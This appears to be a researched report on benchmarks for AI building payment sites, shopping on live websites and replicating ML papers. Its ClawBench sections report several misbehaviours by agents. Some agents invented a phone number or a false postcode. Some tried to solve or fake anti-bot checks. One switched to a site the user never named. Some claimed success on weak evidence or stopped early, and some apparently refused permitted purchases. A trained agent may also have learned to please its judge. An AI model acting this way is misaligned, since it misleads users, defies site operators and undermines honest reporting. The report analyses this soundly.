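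This method depends heavily on which model does the testing. Tran and colleagues had people check 18 of the sites by hand. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official tester at the time, matched the human results on 86% of steps, not far below the 89% to 94% agreement between people. GPT-5.2's results matched on only 36%. Vals AI has since moved to a newer tester and added a second judge model, which reviews the screenshots behind each failed check before the failure counts.

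In March 2026 the best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) with 83.5%, taking about 41 minutes and $22 per application. Claude Sonnet 5.5 (80.9%), Gemini 4 Neon (80.2%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (79.5%, at only $3.23 per application) were close behind. The order at the top could easily be chance, since there are only 50 test applications and the leading models' standard errors in March were between four and five points. Progress since March is probably larger than the 22-point gain, because grading has become stricter. A workflow used to pass if 90% of its steps succeeded, but since November every step must succeed, and Vals AI reports that this lowered scores for all models.

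Fable 5.2's 83.5% is the average share of workflows passed, not the share of sites that are ready to open. Among the applications that the top five models built in March, 8.8% passed every workflow and 12.8% passed none. Those models passed about 56% of workflows on average, and a test application has about 9.5 workflows, so fewer than 1% of applications would have been perfect if failures were independent. The actual share was much higher, so failures evidently cluster in particular applications. The same calculation for Fable 5.2 gives $0.835^{9.5} \approx 0.18$, so its true share of perfect sites is probably well above 18%, but how far above can't be determined from the average alone.

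The average is an even weaker measure of how well a model handles payments, because only nine of the 50 test applications use Stripe. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of workflows on applications that needed neither payments nor email, but about 26% on those nine. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 64% and 38%. Nine is a small sample, and applications with payments may also be more complicated in other ways. A model that passed every workflow on the other 41 applications could score 83.5% overall while passing only 8% on the nine that use Stripe, though such an extreme split is very unlikely.

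The instructions also make the payment work easier than the milestone does. They name the programming tools to use, tell the agent to send customers to a payment page hosted by Stripe, and list the steps for recording a payment. In one of those steps, the site confirms the payment when the customer returns to its success page, instead of waiting for a message from Stripe's server. This would be a mistake in a real shop, because a customer who pays and then closes the browser may never get the order.

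### Stripe's own tests

Stripe's engineers built a narrower benchmark that checks the payment records themselves. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes 11 environments. Some tasks involve only the server, such as moving data or upgrading to a new version of Stripe's software. Others also involve the pages customers see, and a third group consists of exercises on a single feature, such as working out the settings behind 20 ready-made checkout pages. The agent gets a terminal, a browser and a search tool for Stripe's documentation. The best runs averaged 63 turns.

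In one task, the agent replaces an old card form with Stripe's newer checkout page, buys something through it, and submits the purchase ID. The grader can look up the ID at Stripe to see whether it belongs to a successful test payment.

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that involved both the server and the customer's pages, which Liang and Ho had expected the models to struggle with. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises. These models are about a year old, so current ones may do better. But the tasks begin with an existing codebase, which removes much of the work in the survey's milestone. The scores are also averages that include partial credit, even though Liang and Ho consider a mostly correct payment integration a failure.

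Some failures came from poor checking. After upgrading Stripe's software, some agents tested the result with a customer who did not exist and took the error Stripe returned as proof that the connection worked. A more careful agent created test customers first. Another agent accidentally moved the browser's focus away from the checkout form, found that it could no longer type, and gave up, although reloading the page would have fixed the problem.

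Agents may also choose the wrong design before they write any code. Stripe reported in its *Developer keynote* that agents consistently recommend an older, needlessly complicated way of taking payments, and attributed this to outdated training data. Vibe Code Bench can't detect this weakness because its instructions specify the design.

### One payment from specification to verdict

*Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for the faults that cost a shop money. The benchmark is from Ant Group, the company behind the Chinese payment service Alipay, and has nine projects with two tasks each. In the basic task, the agent has to get payments working. The advanced task starts from a working connection, which the agent has to protect against problems such as repeated notifications and unsafe refunds.

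In one basic task, visitors to a gym's website can choose a membership plan and place an order, but the order stays pending because the site isn't connected to Alipay. The agent must add the payment step without replacing the parts that already work.

In a correct solution, the gym's server asks Alipay to create a payment and receives a trade number. It passes the number to the gym's page in the Alipay app, in a field whose name must be capitalized exactly right. After the customer pays, their phone receives a message reporting the result of the payment, and the gym's server receives a notification from Alipay with a digital signature that proves who sent it. The server checks the signature, finds the order, marks it as paid and starts the membership. It must ignore the phone's message when deciding whether the customer has paid, because customers control their phones and could fake the message.

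A demonstration would show a customer paying and a membership starting. Each of the following faults could pass that demonstration:

| Fault | What can go wrong | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The server believes the phone's message | A customer fakes the message and joins for free | Send the message without paying |
| The server does not check the signature | Anyone who finds the right address can report a false payment | Send a notification with a bad signature |
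| The server acts on every notification | Alipay repeats a notification and one payment buys two months | Send the same valid notification twice |
| Each press of the button creates a new payment | An impatient customer pays twice for one order | Press the button twice and count the payments |
| The order is completed only on the success page | A customer pays, closes the app and gets nothing | Pay and close the app at once |

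The marking scheme for the gym task covers the first three faults. Ying and colleagues turned its 26 requirements into automatic checks where they could, using Alipay's test system or a simulated version of it. For requirements that are hard to test by running the code, a judge model reads the code instead. They also tried each task with and without a "skill", a package of Alipay's written guidance that the agent can consult. With the skill, the six models averaged between 69% and 91% across the 18 tasks, about ten points more than without it.

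These scores are also partial. If the 26 requirements counted equally, a site that met all of them except the signature check would score 96%, yet anyone who found the right web address could get free memberships. A tester should therefore treat some requirements as compulsory for this milestone, as a parent would treat the nut allergy in the birthday-party test.

A site that passes every check in the table may still handle money in a way the business did not intend. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, by an adviser who reviews payment systems for large customers, describes integrations that run end to end and look correct but have such gaps. A tester could mark how a site handles money only if the specification stated what should happen, for example when a member cancels halfway through a month.

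### Breaking into the site

Stripe's hosted payment page removes one large risk by keeping card numbers off the site. The site still has to protect passwords, orders and its secret keys. BaxBench tests this kind of protection in server programs that models write for web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The model gets a description of the server's functions and writes the program in one reply, without tools or a chance to test it. The program counts as correct and secure if it passes automatic tests of its functions and withstands a set of prepared attacks.

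*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the published score for Claude Opus 4.5 as 56%, rising to 69% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the attacks exploit. Farinha also ran the newer Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent on all 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks. The model produced 47 working programs out of 56, and attacks succeeded against 13 of those, leaving 34 of the 56 (61%) both correct and secure. Working as an agent therefore did not close the gap between working code and secure code. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) likewise reports that agent scaffolds improved BaxBench results slightly without closing that gap. Neither result covers the models released this autumn.

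Farinha then tested whether the models lacked the skill or simply did not know what was required. In an experiment with Opus 4.5, a separate agent picked out relevant security requirements from a manual, without seeing the attacks, and added them to the prompt. Among working programs, the share that survived every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, 21 instead of 26, so the number that were both correct and secure only rose from 17 to 18. The manual is Farinha's own and the sample is small, so the gain needs confirmation. Some of the new failures were not really faults. One program, for example, rejected the test's password, "pass1", because it was too short. A functional test can therefore fail a site for taking a sensible precaution. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which has 450 tasks, guards against this by running its tests on a vulnerable and a repaired version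 of the same code.

BaxBench probably overstates security, because a program passes if it survives a limited list of attacks. *AutoBaxBuilder* used AI to write new attacks for the same 28 scenarios. The new attacks tested for the same weaknesses more thoroughly in 11 scenarios and covered additional kinds of weakness in six. A manual check of 71 attacks found only one that was unsound.

Results were worse in other tests. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 got 84.9% of tasks working in April 2026 but scored only 24.0% for security, the highest security score on the list. Endor Labs sells security software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications already online and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. The most common problems included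 users reaching data or functions that should be closed to them. The 91% figure should be compared with a human baseline, because the same search would probably find flaws in many sites written by people.

### All three parts on one site

None of these benchmarks tests the whole milestone:

| Benchmark | Starting point | Uses the site as a visitor | Checks payments | Attacks the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
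| Vibe Code Bench | A specification | Yes | Only what a visitor can see | No |
| Stripe's benchmark | Existing code | In some tasks | Yes, including Stripe's records | No |
| Alipay-PIBench | Existing code | In some tasks | Yes, including repeated notifications | Payment faults only |
| BaxBench | A description of the server | No | No general payment test | Yes |

The separate scores are not enough to work out how often an agent builds a site that works for visitors, handles payments correctly and is secure. Suppose an agent builds 100 sites, of which 80 work for visitors, 80 handle payments correctly and 60 are secure. The number that meet all three criteria could be anywhere from 20 to 60, depending on how often the faults occur on the same sites. The published scores are even harder to combine because they come from different models and tasks, and several give partial credit.

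AI has probably already reached the milestone on a lenient reading, which counts a single success by a system built only for this task. A well-funded laboratory could add a separate agent that sends false notifications and attacks each site before release, then have the builder repair what it finds. Given how well general-purpose agents do on the separate parts, it would be surprising if this never produced a sound payment site. This is an inference, and nobody has published a test that would confirm it.

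The evidence is against giving an agent a specification and opening the shop without checking the code. Agents from the first half of 2026 left too many working programs open to attack. This autumn's models score better on building working sites, but there are no comparable results for their security.

A direct test would not be expensive. Vibe Code Bench already has 19 specifications that require Stripe. A tester could remove the instruction about the success page, then check each finished site for false and repeated payments and attack it as BaxBench does. Only sites that pass everything would count. Building all 19 would cost about $420 at Fable 5.2's average cost. The larger expense would be paying professional developers to build the same sites to provide a human baseline.

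## Buying, booking and applying on live websites

An agent can use made-up card numbers to test a shop it has built, because the tester controls the payment account, but it can't use them to buy from someone else's shop. If it submits the final form on a live website, a restaurant may cook a meal that nobody wants, or an employer may receive an application from a person who doesn't exist. If the tester stops the agent before it submits the form, nobody can tell whether it would have finished.

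Most earlier benchmarks used copies of websites, where an order does no harm, or used the live web only for looking things up. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks on live sites that end in a purchase, a booking or an application, and blocked each of these just before it went through.

### How ClawBench stops the last click

When a customer presses "place order", the browser sends the shop's server a request containing what the customer entered. The shop has no record of the order until that request arrives. For each ClawBench task, a person first completed the task in the test browser and identified the request that would finalize it. During an agent's run, software watches the outgoing traffic and captures and blocks only a request that matches the one the person identified. The agent therefore uses the real site almost to the end, and the tester gets a copy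 of what it tried to submit. When Zhang and colleagues checked the software on the human runs, it blocked every final request and no ordinary page loads.

The benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 sites, which volunteers chose from those they regularly use. The tasks include ordering food, applying for a flat, getting insurance quotes and setting up a meeting poll. The agent acts for an invented person, Alex Green, and has Alex's address, résumé, working email account and fake credit card. It starts with an empty browser and has 30 minutes. The instructions give it full permission to log in, buy and apply on Alex's behalf, and tell it not to ask for confirmation.

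Each run produces a video, screenshots, and logs of the network traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares these records with the human run and grades the agent pass or fail. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

### How far to trust a pass

Zhang and colleagues had people review the runs of two agents. The judge's verdicts matched the human ones in 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's, but the second figure obscures a serious problem.

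For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs, the human reviewers passed 53, and they disagreed about 10, so they agreed on 47 passes. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed about 23. Since 10 and 13 add to 23, they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewers 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 completed no tasks if a pass needs both verdicts, and 23 tasks (15%) if either is enough. Its score is low either way, but the published 6.5% is much less certain than it appears.

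A pass also doesn't always mean that the agent reached the final request. The software blocked a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs by all eight agents, yet the judge passed about 215. At least 104 passes, nearly half, came from runs in which the software blocked no final request. Some of these passed because the judge's rules allow a pass if the agent did everything correctly until the site demanded a phone number. The fake card may explain others, because a site that rejects the card early may never send the final request.

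Some passing runs contained false information. One agent made up a phone number and gave it to the charity Make-A-Wish. Another had to get car insurance quotes for Alex, who lives in Toronto, from Insurify, an American service. When the site rejected the Canadian postcode, the agent entered a New York one and collected the quotes. Zhang and colleagues present this as a good recovery from a setback, but the quotes would be useless to Alex. The agent should probably have reported that the site doesn't serve Canadians.

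The comparison with a human run can also be too strict. In one task the agent had to order a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" through DoorDash. It put a 20-piece box in the basket. Zhang and colleagues list this as a wrong product because the human had ordered two boxes of ten. The run would have failed anyway, since the agent didn't finish the checkout.

### What ClawBench leaves out

Zhang and colleagues removed tasks that they could not make safe: paid subscriptions, payments with no single request to block, and tasks that make an irreversible change before the last step. They also excluded sites that require an identity document or a code sent to a phone. Many important errands, such as opening a bank account, fall into these categories.

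A ClawBench score is the share of tasks an agent completes among those that a tester can safely interrupt. An agent without a phone would probably do worse on everyday tasks as a whole than on these tasks, but its customer could read out a verification code from their own phone in a few seconds. A forecast about buying things online should specify whether that counts as human help, although it is closer to approving a payment than to rescuing the agent from a mistake.

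Other parts of the setup make the test harder than ordinary use. A new browser with no history, a recently created email account and a fake card look suspicious to a website. A real customer is often already logged in, with a valid card on file.

Because the request never arrives, ClawBench can't show whether the payment would have cleared or the right item would have come. Most of its tasks also give the agent little to choose between. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose products, but stops before the purchase. The agents search live shops for products that suit a particular person, and a judge model checks the results against a list of that person's preferences, drawn from past purchases and reviews. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents chose poorly, partly because they had trouble taking prices and reviews into account.

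### The April 2026 results

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with one attempt at each task.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 10 minutes |
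| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 8 minutes |

People took a median of under four and a half minutes per task. They completed every task, but only because the benchmark excluded tasks that no person had completed. The eight models all failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was passed by all eight. With one attempt at each task, a score near 33% can vary by about four points in either direction through chance alone.

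Buying went much better than booking or applying. Sonnet 4.6 passed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks, 2 of the 13 travel tasks and none of the 8 job-search tasks. Zhang and colleagues give this breakdown for six of the models, and of those only Haiku 4.5 passed a single job-search task. These groups are small, but the difference between 10 out of 16 and 0 out of 8 is unlikely to be chance. For the milestone of buying a product online, 10 out of 16 is more relevant than the overall 33%.

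### Ability, willingness and permission

An agent may fail to buy something because it can't use the website, it declines to complete the purchase, or the site blocks it. A forecast about what agents can do is mainly about the first reason, but ClawBench counts all three as failures. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs in detail. The third column below is an interpretation of their findings, and some runs had more than one problem.

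| What went wrong | Runs | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier against automated visitors | 8 | Permission |
| The run ended before the final submission | 7 | Unclear |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Ability or permission |
| Wrong version of the product | 4 | Ability |
| Endless repetition of actions | 3 | Ability |
| Invented information | 2 | Ability |

If these 26 runs are typical of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures, barriers stopped it on about 31 tasks. Leaving those tasks out raises its success rate from 33% to roughly 42%. The barriers are a large part of the problem, but even with the login failures left out too, Sonnet 4.6 would still have failed about half the time.

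Agents are easy to recognise. They typically leave 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, while people leave about 200 or more, and they don't move the mouse between clicks. A scaffold could imitate human typing, but if a site uses such signals to exclude software, its operator has made it fairly clear that agents aren't welcome. ClawBench's scoring rules require an agent that meets a "prove you are human" puzzle to try to solve it, and the agent fails if it can't. An agent that stopped at the puzzle and told its user would also fail. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve the puzzle.

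When GLM-5 tried to rent a flat through Zillow, the site required it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. The agent tried and failed, correctly concluded that the check was there to stop automated visitors, and then tried to fake the button press. When that also failed, it moved to a different rental site, although the instruction named Zillow. It never submitted an application anywhere.

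GPT-5.4's failures looked different. It made a median of four tool calls per task, and in at least half its runs the browser sent no requests. In 85 of the 153 runs, the agent ended the session itself. Its low score is weak evidence about its ability to shop, because it often didn't open the website. Zhang and colleagues name safety refusals as one cause of failure but don't count them, so it's unclear how many of these runs were refusals. A poor match between model and scaffold could also be responsible, since changing the scaffold lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score on PostTrainBench by 12 points.

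A user may also want an agent to decline to act. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a newer model, OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps by itself but waits for the user before consequential decisions. That is a sensible policy for many customers making a purchase, but ClawBench's instructions rule it out, so an agent that stops to ask "shall I pay?" fails. A milestone forecast would have to specify whether the agent may ask one such question.

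Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures to hesitation before the last step, because six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation and didn't submit it. Their main example supports this poorly. Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It put both in the basket, opened the checkout and was partway through typing the street name when the run ended, after less than three minutes. Hesitation is unlikely to explain a stop in the middle of a word. The test may have cut the agent off, because ClawBench ends a run once the blocking software catches a final request, and the checkout page had triggered that software by automatically sending a request with an empty address. A tester could find out how many of the other early endings have the same cause by checking what triggered the software in each one.

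### What shops allow and what they publish

Unlike *ClawBench*, which compares agents on a fixed set of tasks, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) compares shops on the same task. It examines whether a shop lets an agent onto its site, whether its pages contain enough information to decide on a purchase, and what evidence would remain if the customer later disputed the purchase. The measurements date from late September and early October 2026.

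The researchers visited sites with a simple program, an automated browser, and an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operates while a person approves each step. The first two identify themselves to the site and never try to get around a barrier. At four large companies (an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service), the researchers used as many of these tools as they needed to read the offer. Three of the four sites blocked both the program and the automated browser at the pages with prices, but the ordinary browser could read all three.

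These four companies were unusually strict. Both announced visitors failed to read the home page at 105 of 555 sites (19%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for shops and 43% for travel sites, although there were only 35 travel sites. If travel sites also block agents that don't announce themselves, that would help explain why Sonnet 4.6 did so badly on travel in ClawBench.

The study can't show that the sites refused these visitors because they announced themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues deliberately sent no unannounced program for comparison, and some sites may block any unfamiliar automated visitor, or anyone from Canada, where the tests ran. The ordinary browser also differed from the other visitors in ways besides not announcing itself. More sites may refuse agents beyond the home page, which is the easiest page to reach.

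An agent that gets into a site still has to decide whether to buy. At the resort, the nightly rate included a compulsory charge, but the page didn't give the tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. It could still correctly decide to decline, because the customer wanted free cancellation until the day before arrival and the resort's rules clearly didn't allow it. ClawBench can't give credit for declining, because all of its human runs are meant to end in a submission. A fuller test of shopping would include some tasks in which the agent should buy nothing.

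The same gap appeared in a larger check of 330 online shops, nearly all retailers. The simple program could work out the total price at only 18 of them using the pages a visitor can read before opening a basket. It failed at 178, mostly because the tax was missing, and reached no verdict on the rest. These results probably overstate the problem, because shops commonly show the tax at checkout, which a shopping agent could open but the program was not allowed to. When an AI model rechecked a sample of the program's verdicts on prices and terms, it agreed with only 57% of the failures.

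### Whether a shop may keep agents out

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main US legal test so far. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued, complaining among other things that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that the customers' permission made no difference.

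The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the customer accesses the site, using the assistant as a tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

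The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in hacking law and to the facts before them. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's own servers. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

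Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that unauthorised agents break the conditions of use those customers had accepted. On 21 September Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

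Amazon said it blocked Muse for security, privacy and transparency reasons, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. One objection was that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. This is reasonable, since a shop can't decide how to treat agents it can't recognise. But developers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because many sites in the study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues turned away visitors that identified themselves. Shops and developers might resolve this with signed requests that prove who runs an agent, if shops then let some agents in.

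Customers have already used agents to buy things on Amazon, so any forecast that required only one online purchase by an agent has come true. A forecast that agents will do this reliably is harder to check on live sites, because the result also depends on whether the shop blocks the agent. An agent could have passed a test on Amazon one weekend and failed the same test on Monday, even though the agent hadn't changed. Testers can report blocked runs separately, with their dates, and give the success rate both with and without them.

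### Newer scores on live sites

The April results are a poor guide to current ability because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released several stronger models since then. Better models won't necessarily remove the barriers, because a more skilful shopping agent still needs the site's permission.

ClawBench now has a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, with more shopping, forms and logins. To score a run, software first checks whether the agent's final request had the right address and form, then a judge model checks whether the request's contents match the instruction. A run passes only if it meets both conditions, so an agent can no longer pass by stopping at a phone check.

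In May 2026 ClawBench's leaderboard listed one model for this set, "openrouter-owl-alpha". It reached the final request in 63 tasks (48.5%) but passed only 24 (18.5%), because the contents of the other 39 requests were wrong. On the open web, those 39 would have been wrong orders, bookings or applications, which are worse for a customer than an agent that gives up. The second set therefore reveals a type of error that a single pass rate would hide. The leaderboard ranks models by how often they reach the final request, which favours agents that submit carelessly. Another ClawBench leaderboard ranks them by passes, which is the better measure for anyone considering using one.

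Results on live sites had been disappointing before. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, most of which involve looking something up. Later studies on live sites supported the paper's doubts, finding that agents complete far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested, according to a summary of the research by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues.

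Agents tested afterwards did not do much better. The highest score on *Online Mind2Web*, a Princeton team's leaderboard, is 42.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) with a scaffold called SeeAct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier, scored 39.3%. With 300 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of almost three points, so this gap could be chance. The other GPT-5 entry scored only 32.0%, which suggests that the choice of scaffold mattered more than half a year of new models. The Princeton team has since stopped adding models. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentioned the Mind2Web benchmark only for speed and gave no success rate.

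### Copies of websites and computers

Controlled environments avoid most of these difficulties, since no shop blocks the agent. WebArena, from 2024, has 812 tasks on copies of five websites. OSWorld, from the same year, has 369 tasks on a simulated computer with nine applications. Both benchmarks became standard measures of progress, and some forecasters in 2025 predicted future OSWorld scores. Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on such tests than on ClawBench. Because the tasks differ as well as the setting, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to bot barriers and how much to harder tasks.

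On OSWorld 2.0, the newer version of the benchmark, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needs about 40 minutes for each task and Sol about 75. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2%. The times come from simulations of how long the model and the computer take to respond. All three scores are for the part of the benchmark that works without an internet connection, so they provide no evidence about performance on live websites.

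They are also partial scores. Let $P$ be the average partial score, $f$ the share of tasks that the agent finishes, and $q$ the average credit it gets on the tasks it doesn't finish. Then

$$P = f + (1-f)\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{P-q}{1-q}$$

OpenAI gives $P = 0.726$ for GPT-6 Astra but not $f$ or $q$. The possible success rates cover a very wide range:

| Average credit on unfinished tasks ($q$) | Share of tasks finished ($f$) |
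|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra may therefore finish most of these tasks or very few of them. It is reasonable to compare the three models' partial scores, since they come from the same set of tasks. However, the 72.6% score is not comparable with Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% on ClawBench, which gives no credit for unfinished tasks.

Suppose a tester scored the interrupted purchase at Soko Glam by giving equal credit for adding the cleanser, adding the serum, opening the checkout, filling in the address and submitting the order. Sonnet 4.6 did the first three, so it would score 60% even though the customer would receive nothing.

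## Replicating and writing machine-learning papers

When an agent replicates a paper, a tester can compare its results with the published ones. New research has no published results to compare with, so someone has to judge whether the paper is good. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that AI could replicate a paper by about 2035, and that it could run a study and write the paper by about 2042.

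### Replicating a paper without its code

The best-known replication test is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected for special attention in 2024. The agent gets the paper and a short addendum in which the original authors clarify vague points. The agent then has to write all the code, run the experiments and submit a script that repeats them. In the first tests, it had up to 12 hours and one A10, a modest data-centre processor. A run with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400.

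The agent may search the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. After each run, they copied the agent's work to a fresh machine and ran its script there, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off copied numbers as results.

The addendum gives more help than the survey's wording mentions. It is probably needed, because papers often leave out details. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, notes that replication typically reveals these gaps and that filling them takes some of the same exploration as new research.

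### How the scoring tree works

Each paper has a tree-shaped marking scheme, which the agent never sees. The top of the tree is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. This splits into individual contributions, which split further until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or about 416 per paper. Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

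A final requirement scores 1 or 0. Some ask whether the code looks correct, some whether the experiment ran, and some whether the result agrees with the paper. Every requirement above them gets the weighted average of the requirements directly below it:

$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of each requirement below and $w_i$ is its weight, which reflects importance and not difficulty.

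Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate, and that removing one component eliminates the gain. The main comparison might have weight 3, and the test without the component weight 1.

| Branch | Requirement | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The code for both methods is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Main comparison | Both methods ran | 1 | 1 |
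| Main comparison | The new method is more accurate | 2 | 0 |
| Without the component | The code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Without the component | The experiment ran | 1 | 0 |
| Without the component | The gain disappears | 2 | 0 |

The main comparison scores $(1+1+0)/4 = 0.5$ and the other branch scores $1/4 = 0.25$. The total is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.25}{4} \approx 0.44$$

The agent scores 44% without reproducing either of the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues included the requirements about code and execution so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Gradual scoring is useful for tracking progress, but it is awkward for testing whether an agent has reached a milestone.

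A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only whether the code looks correct. The agent in the example would score 100% on it. In actual tests with the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

### How far to trust the judge

Marking one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. To check the judge, they marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the verdicts on each requirement. The judge agreed with the human marks on 83% of requirements, while random guessing would have agreed on 48%. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures, was also 0.83.

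The judge errs on one requirement in six, but over hundreds of requirements many of these errors cancel out, except when a replication is almost perfect or almost worthless. If the judge erred equally often on met and unmet requirements, a perfect replication would score about 83% and a worthless one about 17%. GPT-4o scored only 4.1%, so the judge evidently passes fewer unmet requirements than that in weak work. Its accuracy on nearly complete work is less clear, because the check used only partial replications. This gap hardly mattered in 2025, when every score was low, but it matters now.

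### From 21% to 93%

In the first results, from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored less than 10%. Most of the models stopped early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. With a scaffold that didn't let them stop, o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, these averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day, much as the experts did in RE-Bench. The comparison slightly favours the people, because it uses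 their best attempts but o1's average, and they could use AI assistants. Even so, their replications were far from complete after more than a normal week's work.

Scores have since risen greatly. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen published PaperBench scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. All are about twice the human score or more. They are comparable with the 2025 figures only if Qwen used the full benchmark with a similar judge. Qwen has an interest in ranking its own model first, but three rival models also scored at least 80%, so its marketing is unlikely to explain the overall rise.

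Memorization could explain part of this result. The papers date from 2024, and the original code for almost all of them is online, so newer models may have seen it in training, as Starace and colleagues warned. But memorization can't easily explain why the previous Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored only 64.8%, since that model also came out long after the papers. Training aimed at replication may also have contributed. Hughes trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs other coding agents, on replication tasks, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from training. An automatic judge supplied the training signal, so Faraday may partly have learned what such a judge rewards, although Hughes reports that the judge agrees with human assessments.

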